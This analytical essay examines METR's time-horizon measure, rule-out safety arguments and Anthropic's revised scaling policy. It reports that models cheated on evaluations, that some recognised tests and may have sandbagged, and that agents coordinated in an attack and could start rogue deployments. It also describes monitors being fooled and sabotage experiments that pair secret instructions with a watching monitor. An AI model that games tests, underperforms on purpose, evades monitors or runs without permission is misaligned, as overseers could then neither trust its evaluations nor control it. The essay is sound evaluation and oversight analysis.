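The rule-out argument works only if the testers elicited the model's best performance. For Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, its highest budget so far, and saw only modest gains beyond five million. METR also tried OpenAI's agent software, which did worse than its own. It then recalculated the horizon under assumptions more generous to the model. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Removing those tasks and also counting successful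 cheating as success raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours, only just under the ceiling.

The model must also not have underperformed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. For GPT-5, METR had another AI model read 789 runs, and it found no clear evidence of sandbagging. For Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. An AI monitor flagged seven, and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. A similar check had caught 79 percent of artificial examples of sandbagging. These checks are respectable, but they mostly depend on the model writing down what it is doing, and METR admitted it might not find direct evidence even if a model was sandbagging.

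Models' ability to recognise tests makes this premise harder to defend. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was in a test and changed its approach. In one run it correctly named the METR task, though in others it guessed wrong. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that when GPT-5 acted covertly, it was less likely to mention that it was being tested. In its system card, OpenAI treats this as some evidence that the model's behaviour partly depends on whether it thinks it is in a test. By November, METR expected models like Codex-Max to recognise its tasks fairly easily.

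The newest evidence is ambiguous. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. The model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise them and not say so. METR observed substantial awareness of its situation in the same model, which makes the first explanation somewhat less likely.

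If a model has seen a test's answers in training, its score goes up, so an evaluator trying to rule out risk who still finds a low horizon can be more confident that the model is weak. But the model can also recognise the test more easily, which makes deliberate underperformance harder to exclude.

Finally, no large gain may follow soon after the test. METR can't measure a future breakthrough, so it asks the developer. Its "assurance checklist", which it introduced with GPT-5, is a series of questions about how the company trained the model and what the company already knows. For Codex-Max, OpenAI stated, among other things:

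- It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- It had shared any tools or techniques known to improve performance drastically.
- The measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute.
- METR's assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling were reasonable.

METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the published report, although METR says their review didn't change its conclusions. METR had little time as well. On 12 November OpenAI told it that a bug might have affected the model under test and that it should ideally repeat its evaluations, and METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. The checklist is still a clear improvement on testing without it, because only the developer knows some of this information, but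 it makes part of the argument for ruling out risk depend on the company that wants to release the model.

### Whether a catastrophe needs a long task

All of this assumes that serious harm requires long tasks. *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?* makes the assumption explicit and argues that, to kill 100 million people, an AI system acting alone would have to do work equivalent to at least a year of skilled human labour, or 2,000 hours. Models at the time had a horizon of about two hours, a thousandth of that. Closing the gap would take ten doublings, or five years if horizons doubled every six months.

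That buffer has shrunk quickly. On METR's November 2026 figures, a model with a 40-hour horizon falls short of the bar by a factor of only 50. That is 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

In a reply to the essay, a reader argues that the relevant length is that of a task's longest indivisible piece. Language models can already write a billion words of fiction, which would take a person far more than a year, because the job splits into short pieces. The reader doubts that every catastrophe contains an indivisible piece a year long. Coordinated cyberattacks on infrastructure around the world, for instance, might consist of many moderate tasks and a reasonably coherent plan.

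This objection is convincing, and later events have given it some support. Business Standard reports that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate with one another and kept up the attack for several days, with hundreds eventually taking part. METR's time horizon describes what one agent does with one task, so it doesn't directly measure what hundreds of agents can do by dividing up the work.

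### When the argument ran out

The rule-out argument weakened in stages. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November already noted that most tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and that leading models could complete many of them. To check how long a horizon its suite could measure, METR also combined the best result any model had achieved on each task. This hypothetical composite agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks, so it was doubtful that the suite could have identified a model at the 20-hour ceiling.

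METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

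By then METR could no longer rule out the smaller harm by arguing that agents were unable to cause it. It could still rule out the larger one, though mostly for reasons other than task length. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of their opponents.

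Monitoring therefore became a bigger part of the safety case. A METR researcher inside Anthropic acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been monitoring the researcher's notes. Since current models have to reason in writing to solve hard problems, METR thinks they would find it very hard to evade monitoring in the same way. That may be true, but it is a claim about oversight, not about the length of tasks a model can complete.

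In June, METR got three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated in some runs. When METR (2026) discarded those runs, the confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, and the upper bound is more than five working years. METR nonetheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

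The conclusion was probably right, but the argument for it was weaker than the one in November, when METR measured Codex-Max, confirmed that it fitted the trend and only then projected the trend forward. The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was too uncertain to confirm this, so METR partly assumed the trend it would normally have tested.

The November 2026 estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is twice METR's old 20-hour ceiling and well within the "tens of hours" suggested for automating AI research. This doesn't show that AI research is now automated, because in October OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the company's own research tasks, even those of four to eight hours. METR had argued that a model below 20 hours was safe in two particular respects, but not that a model above 20 hours was dangerous. Once a model passes such a ceiling, its time horizon is no longer evidence of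 safety, and evaluators need other evidence to decide whether it is dangerous.

### Cheap tests that decide when costly ones begin

A measure of general ability can also be used more modestly, to decide when expensive testing should start. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, uses benchmark scores for this purpose instead of task length. For each of several general tests, such as question answering, mathematics and programming, a developer fills in a maximum score below what the best models achieved in early 2024. Together these maximums form the "general capability threshold".

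The developer also sets "pre-hazard thresholds" on easy-to-run tests in worrying areas. One example is a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, on which human experts score 79 percent. If a model stays below every limit and the developer hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data, then under the template, the model counts as safe to develop and release with respect to catastrophic risk. Exceeding any one limit triggers the more demanding measures.

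Those measures start with a search for tasks the model robustly cannot do, even after the kind of effort a malicious person with its weights might make. The developer repeats this search at least every six months, and whenever a new model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. If the developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, it must put safeguards in place or halt.

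The design suits a small developer, which would waste a lot of money by running weapons-related experiments on a model far weaker than those already on the market. But it assumes that a model's dangerous skills are not much more advanced than its general ones. The ban on special biological training covers the most obvious exception, and the pre-hazard tests should catch some of the others.

### How much warning a 40-hour trigger gives

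Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, and its newest model has a horizon of 12 hours. The 40-hour figure is invented, but 12 hours was METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon must double log₂(40/12) ≈ 1.74 times to reach the threshold, so the warning time is 1.74 times the doubling time. With METR's three doubling times from January 2026, that is 155, 228 or 340 days.

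These figures are based on the 12-hour estimate alone, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The table shows how much that uncertainty affects the figures.

| Doubling time | Warning if the true horizon is 5 hours | 12 hours | 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 267 days | 155 days | none: trigger already passed |
| 131 days | 393 days | 228 days | none: trigger already passed |
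| 196 days | 588 days | 340 days | none: trigger already passed |

So the developer may have more than a year and a half to prepare, or may already be late. If the upper half of the interval follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model has already passed 40 hours is roughly one in twelve.

Even a correct estimate gives less warning in practice. METR's 60-day allowance for unreleased models would cut 155 days to 95. Testing every six months, the minimum the template requires, could miss the crossing, because at an 89-day doubling time the horizon would go from 12 hours to about 50 between tests. The frontier actually took about seven months to go from 12 hours to about 40, which is close to the middle row. But METR published the 40-hour figure only in November, after OpenAI had released the model, so a developer that waited for METR's number would have had no warning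 of the crossing.

The calculation also assumes steady growth. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) mentions a good argument that growth will eventually speed up, because a system that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. It adds that one prominent forecast of when AI will automate coding varies between 2028 and 2050 depending on a single assumption about that speed-up.

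All this makes the horizon a poor choice for the threshold that would oblige a developer to restrict or withhold a model. The note's writer, who was one of the original study's main authors, says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is three and a half hours or six and a half. A fixed number has the advantage that outsiders can check it, whereas a company can more easily bend an expert judgement in its own favour. But the three scorings of GPT-5.6 Sol would still have left plenty of room for dispute.

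The horizon is much more useful as an early alarm. If a false alarm leads only to some weeks of closer testing, the developer can respond to the upper end of the interval. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. With an interval that wide, a 40-hour alarm would go off when the estimate reached about 7 hours. That is two and a half doublings, or between seven and sixteen months, before the estimate itself would reach 40 hours.

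*The “Length” of “Horizons”* compares forecasts of this kind to using Stone Age canoeing records to predict the date of the Moon landing, since progress on simple tasks may be a poor guide to when much harder abilities will arrive. This is a serious objection to the warning times in the table. It is a much weaker objection to using a low score to put off costly tests, because the author accepts that a model which routinely fails at simple things probably can't yet do the dangerous ones.

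If reaching a given task length triggers a closer study, there must also be enough people to do that study. Business Standard reports that METR had around 35 employees in 2026 and was struggling to hire researchers despite ample funding. The leading companies also tend to approach a given horizon within months of one another, so several studies may be needed at about the same time. A developer should therefore say in advance what happens if nobody finishes the study in time. METR's template sensibly calls for the same safeguards when testers haven't ruled out a capability as when they have found it.

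## Does task length track danger or economic usefulness?

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Companies pay for that work, so critics can object that the horizon tracks economic usefulness more closely than risk, and that using it as a trigger ties safety measures to the wrong quantity. Longer test tasks and better statistics wouldn't answer this objection, because a developer who knew a model's exact horizon still wouldn't know whether the model was dangerous.

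### Wages saved and harm done

In its January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50 percent success rate. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, a model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a $500 job. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, the largest group of tasks in the original suite consists of "economically useful" ones, such as setting up a web server.

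Harm depends on several things that task length doesn't measure, including the domain. When METR applied its method outside software, it found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. It puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. We can therefore infer little from a long software horizon about how well a model could guide somebody through laboratory work.

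A model's time horizon also leaves out access, intent, propensity and safeguards. It is the same whether a company monitors how people use the model or lets anyone download the weights, and it doesn't change if twice as many people want to misuse the model.

Task length can understate or overstate danger. A chemist could supply the one missing detail in a poison recipe within a minute, and typing in a stolen password takes seconds. But one of METR's eight-hour tasks is speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which threatens nobody. A trigger based on length could lead to strict controls on an excellent accounting assistant and miss a weaker model trained on pathogen data.

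The objection goes slightly too far if it treats METR's tasks as ordinary office work. *How to game the METR plot* criticises METR for having only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for models at the time. Most of them were machine-learning engineering or "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. OpenAI had openly trained its coding models on such skills, so the essay argues that progress on the chart is likely to generalise poorly. For a safety trigger, though, this focus is partly useful, because breaking into systems and building AI models are two of the abilities that frontier safety frameworks track most closely, even if firms also pay for them.

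### Ten tries and ten steps

The 50 percent line causes a separate problem, because the same success rate is much more useful to some users than to others. An attacker may have ten tries and need only one success, while a firm may need all ten steps of a process to work. If each try or step succeeds independently with probability p, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^10, and the firm's chance of completing the process is p^10. At p = 0.5, the attacker succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and the firm 0.1 percent.

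A single failure may expose a saboteur inside a company. The danger then depends on how many times it succeeds before failing, which averages p / (1 − p) if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p.

| Success rate per attempt | Attacker: at least one success in ten tries | Firm: ten successes in a row | Saboteur: average successes before the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 |
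| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 11% | 4 |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% | 99 |

For even odds of succeeding overall, the attacker needs a success rate of only 6.7 percent per try, while the firm needs 93.3 percent per step. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. On its curve, it meets the firm's requirement on tasks of about three minutes and the attacker's on tasks of more than 400 hours. The second figure isn't a reliable estimate, since it lies far beyond the longest task METR had. But if the relevant length can vary this much for one model, a 50% horizon can't be a general measure of what people can do with that model.

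A developer that worries about cheap, repeatable attacks should therefore set its success threshold well below 50%, which would trigger safety measures too late, or count a task as within reach once the model solves it once in many attempts. For sabotage, or for an AI system that has to evade its developers for weeks, the 80% horizon is more informative, and a 99% horizon would be better still. A 99% horizon would also be closest to what many businesses need. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

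The 99% horizon is the hardest to measure. Epoch AI calculates that a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than one minute, but the last figure naively extends the fitted curve. METR estimates that measuring it properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. The 80% horizon also relies on the fitted curve, though less so. METR derives it from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so getting better at very long tasks can shorten a model's 80% horizon.

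The table also assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. METR reports that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Ten tries at a randomly picked task of this length would therefore produce at least one success about two-thirds of the time, instead of 99.9 percent. An attacker can partly avoid this problem by moving on to another target, which amounts to a new task. The firm usually can't replace the step it is stuck on, but it can find out which tasks the model always gets right and automate only those.

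A failure matters to a saboteur only if somebody notices it, and a botched attempt to plant a security hole might look like an ordinary bug. If a saboteur succeeds half the time and monitors recognise one failure in ten, it averages ten successes before being caught, compared with one if monitors recognised every failure. METR has started to study this directly. In the experiments that The Indian Express describes, researchers give a model an ordinary assignment and a secret instruction, such as slipping a subtle bug into the code, while a second model watches for suspicious behaviour. How often the first model carries out the secret instruction undetected is a much better measure of sabotage risk than its time horizon.

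### Whether dangerous skills rise with general ability

Defenders of general measures can reply that a proxy only has to rise and fall with danger, not resemble it. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* accepts this in principle, giving the example of Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract visual patterns whose scores correlate with seemingly unrelated abilities.

Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, much as people's scores on different mental tests correlate. This correlation lets Epoch AI combine dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The logarithm of METR's time horizon correlates quite well with the ECI, even though the ECI isn't measured in human hours.

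In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far this pattern extends to safety benchmarks. They gave dozens of language models a general capability score and compared it with the models' safety results. Results on many safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, correlated strongly with general capability. The correlation was much weaker for tests of social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). More capable models also answered more questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

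This supports the reply fairly well for dangerous knowledge. A developer that sees general ability rise should expect hazardous knowledge to rise too, unless it has deliberately removed that knowledge. The reply is much weaker for safeguards and propensity, because a model can become more capable without becoming harder to jailbreak. The title refers to the further risk that companies will present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, since the same training improves scores on both.

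There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these correlations. First, models have improved at almost everything since 2023, so almost any two abilities correlate when the sample includes several generations. We can't infer from this whether, of two models released in the same month, the one with the longer horizon knows more about pathogens. Second, a developer can't use a correlation alone to decide where to put the threshold. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different absolute horizons. If horizons for visual computer use were still 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a 40-hour software horizon would correspond to a visual computer use horizon of between 24 minutes and an hour. A developer would need to study each dangerous skill separately to find the software horizon at which it becomes worrying, and the results of that study would probably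 be a better trigger than the horizon.

### Long plans and AI research

Another reply concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. To do this for long, the system would have to pursue a plan over many steps, recover from mistakes and adapt when people responded. METR's tasks measure a related ability. A typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them separately. METR (2025) says its research aims to find better predictors of abilities that could lead to loss of control, an aim that has little to do with pricing labour.

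This reply is sound but limited, because it makes a long horizon a precondition of one kind of danger, not a measure of it. It doesn't cover a person who uses a model to plan a crime, since the person can keep track of the plan. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can act alone; METR lists this misreading first. METR's tasks involve no collaboration or back-and-forth with a person, so nobody has defined what a three-year horizon would mean for a job full of both. And a model that could sustain a long plan might have no tendency to start a harmful one. METR acknowledges this gap, and its progress report for December 2025 to February 2026 describes plans to assess whether models would take catastrophic actions in practice.

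The strongest reply is that for AI research, usefulness and risk are nearly the same. One widely discussed danger is that AI speeds up AI development so much that nobody has time to understand or control the results. The economic benefit causes this risk, because faster research also shortens the time between one generation of models and the next.

OpenAI's figures suggest how valuable coding agents already are to its researchers. The company asked them what they would trade to keep their best agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth of these agents a day at list prices. Because OpenAI builds AI, these numbers indicate not only demand for a product but also, roughly, how much AI contributes to its own improvement. METR's *Independent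 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that contribution more directly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

Even so, more useful agents don't always mean more risk, since agents that speed up safety research are useful and presumably reduce the danger. The argument also supports measuring how much agents speed up research, not measuring their time horizon. METR says that to convert a time horizon into a speed-up, a researcher would need to know how long people spend instructing the model, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the rest of the task themselves. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A more capable model may need help half as often, but its failures will probably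 be more complicated and take longer to fix.

### Whether task length tracks usefulness

The usefulness objection assumes that the horizon at least tracks economic value, and the evidence for that is mixed. One test is METR's randomised trial of early 2025, in which experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects and could use AI only on a randomly chosen subset. AI tools slowed them down by 19 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

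This result is narrow, because the developers knew their code extremely well and used tools from early 2025. But METR's chart had already been rising steeply for years by then. The models they used could complete some software tasks that take a person about an hour, yet evidently didn't save these developers any time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Dubach reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers from the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18 percent less time, and new recruits in an estimated 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9 percent slowdown, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference or slowed developers down.

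The new trial also had a selection problem that the first had largely avoided. METR (2026) explained in February that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Dubach reports that 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most, which makes the measured benefit too small. Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer reflected how much they got done. METR called the data an unreliable signal. The Indian Express nevertheless reported that METR now estimated the real speed-up at about 20 percent, which matches only the estimate for the returning developers.

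*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected to finish much faster with AI. This fits METR's explanation, since developers who can predict where AI will help them can also keep those tasks out of the trial.

If we take the central estimates for the returning developers at face value, AI went from making tasks take 19 percent longer to making them take 18 percent less time. The speed of AI-assisted work relative to unassisted work therefore rose by a factor of about 1.45. Lewis estimates that time horizons rose fivefold over roughly the same period, so usefulness rose with the horizon, but by far less.

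Studies of output show a similar pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose work MIT Sloan summarised in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. By those figures, each release now involves up to about twice as much coding activity. Some of the extra activity may be wordier code that does the same job. Some is probably real work that has to wait while people review it or decide what to build. Users also don't have more time for new programs just because more are available.

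Prices also don't fit the chart's pattern. OpenAI built a benchmark called SWE-Lancer from freelance software jobs with known fees. A job's fee should be a reasonable guide to the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between the fee and a model's success rate. In METR's note, the writer says they still don't know why.

The horizon is also a weak measure of economic value. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate every job. In its follow-up work, models did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole instead of checking it automatically. The horizon best measures the ability to finish self-contained software tasks, and both usefulness and danger depend only loosely on that ability.

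Task length is a loose guide to both danger and economic usefulness, but it may track danger more closely. A company has to check, integrate and maintain the code a model writes, which offsets much of the benefit. An attacker doesn't care whether the code is readable or still works next year, and can discard nine failed attempts out of ten. Smaller productivity gains than expected are therefore no evidence that misuse will also do less harm than expected.

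### Steps of unequal size

People also use the chart to judge how big each advance was, and Lewis has a more basic objection to this use. Comparing the sizes of advances requires an interval scale, on which each unit stands for the same amount of the thing measured. Degrees Celsius are an interval scale for temperature, but exam marks aren't one for mathematical ability, since a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but not 50 percent better.

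Treating task length as a direct measure of ability leads to strange conclusions. METR's later estimates put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's at 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute step between them would be a greater advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that this example is perhaps unfair, because the intervals around such long horizons are very wide and the same step looks much smaller on the 80% horizon. But exponential curves regularly produce such results.

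His explanation is that human time rises exponentially with difficulty. A child takes a while to work out a multiplication that an adult remembers, and the same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers quickly. Few people would conclude that the student is thousands of times better at mathematics. On this view, a steady improvement in ability looks exponential when converted into hours. METR's own data fit this explanation. The share of tasks that models solve has risen roughly linearly, and each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The ECI, which rises steadily, and the time horizon, which rises exponentially, then show almost the same trend on different scales.

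The ECI doesn't settle which picture is right, because the size of its steps depends on the formula that converts benchmark scores into ability. It also isn't fully independent evidence that progress sped up in 2024. Test developers introduced many harder reasoning benchmarks around the time reasoning models appeared, and METR's chart moves from very short tasks to multi-step ones at a similar point. If the newer tests separate strong models from slightly weaker ones more sharply, both charts would bend upwards even at a constant rate of progress. Lewis rightly calls his evidence for this far from conclusive, but the possibility makes the agreement between the two charts weaker evidence than it seems.

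This criticism mostly doesn't affect fixed thresholds. A developer checking whether a model has passed 40 hours only needs the scale to rank models correctly, and Lewis accepts that benchmarks roughly do. Safety buffers are a bigger problem because they depend on the size of improvements. METR argued in August 2025 that its conclusions about GPT-5 would hold even after another improvement as large as the last one. For the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, an equally large improvement could mean adding the same 426 minutes, which gives about 19 hours, or multiplying by the same factor, which gives about 29. METR's 20-hour ceiling for OpenAI's models lies between the two. Choosing multiplication doesn't solve the problem by itself, because Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in METR's scale.

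METR's usual defence is that the trend matters more than the exact horizon of any one model. This works well for predicting when models will complete month-long software tasks, because the prediction is itself about task length and doesn't require assuming that hours measure intelligence. It doesn't help with estimating how much more dangerous a model with twice the horizon is. For that, Lewis recommends concrete evidence about the specific danger, which for cyber risk would include incidents, insurance premiums, newly reported software flaws and dedicated tests.

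### The chart's effect on investment

Some critics think the chart has made AI riskier by helping to attract investment. Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks. They extended METR's seven-month doubling time and concluded that agents should reliably do a day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. But that doubling time is for tasks that agents complete 50 percent of the time, which is well short of "reliably". The Indian Express reports that AI companies have competed for the longest horizon and that some people say, with perhaps only slight exaggeration, that the chart is holding up the global stock market.

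One researcher who built a task for METR's suite now regrets this kind of work. He thinks the chart gives investors and AI companies more useful information than it gives the public, who already have a fair sense of what AI can do from using it. He compares it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Carver Mead, who coined the term, said in 1992 that the law had become partly self-fulfilling because each chip company invested enough to keep up with the curve.

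It is hard to tell how much the chart influenced investment. Investors who cite it might have invested without it. METR published the first version in March 2025, after the industry had committed to larger models and to training them by reinforcement learning. Investors could also see sales growing, which is normally a better reason to buy shares than a nonprofit's benchmark.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart also helped start a campaign to slow AI development before the idea reached the front pages in the summer of 2026, with support from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They also cite a comparison with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped focus attention on climate change. The chart may have encouraged both investment and caution, but nobody has shown which effect was larger.

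METR takes free computing credits from the large AI companies but no money, and its staff told the newspaper that they aren't rooting for any outcome. Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher there, said that METR picks the questions it thinks most valuable for the world to have answered, "And then the answers are what they are." This is a reasonable position for a measuring organisation, but it doesn't really answer the complaint. METR chooses what to measure, and an honest measurement can still help people who want to build faster more than it helps those who want to slow down.

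While a long time horizon attracts customers and investors, companies have good reason to help METR get the best performance out of their models. If they had to delay a release because of a long horizon, they would gain from a low score on the test used as the trigger, and might put less effort into elicitation or dispute the scoring of borderline runs.

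## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The usefulness and danger of AI overlap most in AI research, where Anthropic has a threshold based on the pace of progress rather than task length. The company meets it when AI helps to double the speed at which its models improve. On 10 November 2026, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

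### Why faster research counts as a risk

Faster AI research creates danger indirectly, through what researchers can then build and how little time everyone else has to prepare for it. METR warns that extreme and risky abilities could emerge suddenly if AI greatly accelerates its own development. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, makes a similar point in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He writes that the rate of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

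Many precautions take a roughly fixed amount of time. Suppose a developer tests its models every six months and needs a year to build a new safeguard. If AI progress doubles in speed, the models gain what used to be a year's worth of progress between tests, and two years' worth before the safeguard is ready. A safety buffer that used to be large enough would then need to be twice as large. Lawmakers and the people who patch software face the same problem, and their work may not have sped up at all.

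The speedup could also compound, because better models do more of the research that produces better models. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their successors without human help. A doubled pace might then last only briefly before progress became much faster.

People may also lose track of what is going on. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses its Claude models to accelerate its own work. If AI agents write most of the code and run most of the experiments, mistakes and sabotage are harder to detect.

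AI can speed up safety research too, and if safeguards improved as fast as capabilities, the problem of calendar time would mostly go away. But Anthropic's figures don't suggest an even split. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one week of July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI was driving, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs people more than computers. Even so, the amount of uncounted safety work would have to be large for the split to be even.

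### How a promise to pause became a plan

Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The measures came in graduated sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. If a model became too capable for Anthropic's existing safeguards, the company would have to stop until it had better ones.

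In the October 2024 version of the policy, autonomous research was grounds for raising the required level to ASL-3, as were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. By version 2.2, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities.

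On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which it calls a voluntary framework. This version dropped the promise to pause. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, says that "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" replaced the promise. These are lists of goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. The company also promised regular Risk Reports.

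Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company made the change because unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company stops while the others continue at full speed, so he presented the rewrite as a renewed commitment to safety.

Tech Trenches accepts that logic but finds it alarming, because it sees the most safety-focused company in the industry giving up its one binding promise as soon as it became a disadvantage. The post notes that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion in the month it dropped it, but doesn't claim to know that the valuation caused the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator thezvi adds that people had made important decisions based on the old promises. He calls the new version "a plan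 of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

Kaplan may well be right about the effect of one company pausing alone. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so it could have reasoned the same way when it made the promise. A promise to stop is useful only when stopping would hurt the company that made it. Anyone who relied on this promise now has good reason to trust the next one less.

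The rewrite also changed the research threshold. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which readers soon found unclear. Anthropic acknowledged that people could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 added a clearer definition, which Anthropic said didn't significantly change the policy's substance.

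### The current wording

In Zinner's account of the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is *replacement*, in which a single model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

The other is *doubling*: Anthropic makes as much progress in a single year as it would make in "two years at baseline". Several conditions apply:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough.
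- The baseline has two parts. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without them.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- It must seem likely that a continuation of the trend would produce even greater acceleration.

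The replacement condition is a capability threshold in the usual sense, because it describes what one model can do. The doubling condition describes a series of models and the company that builds them, so testers could examine Anthropic's newest model at length and still not know whether the company had met it.

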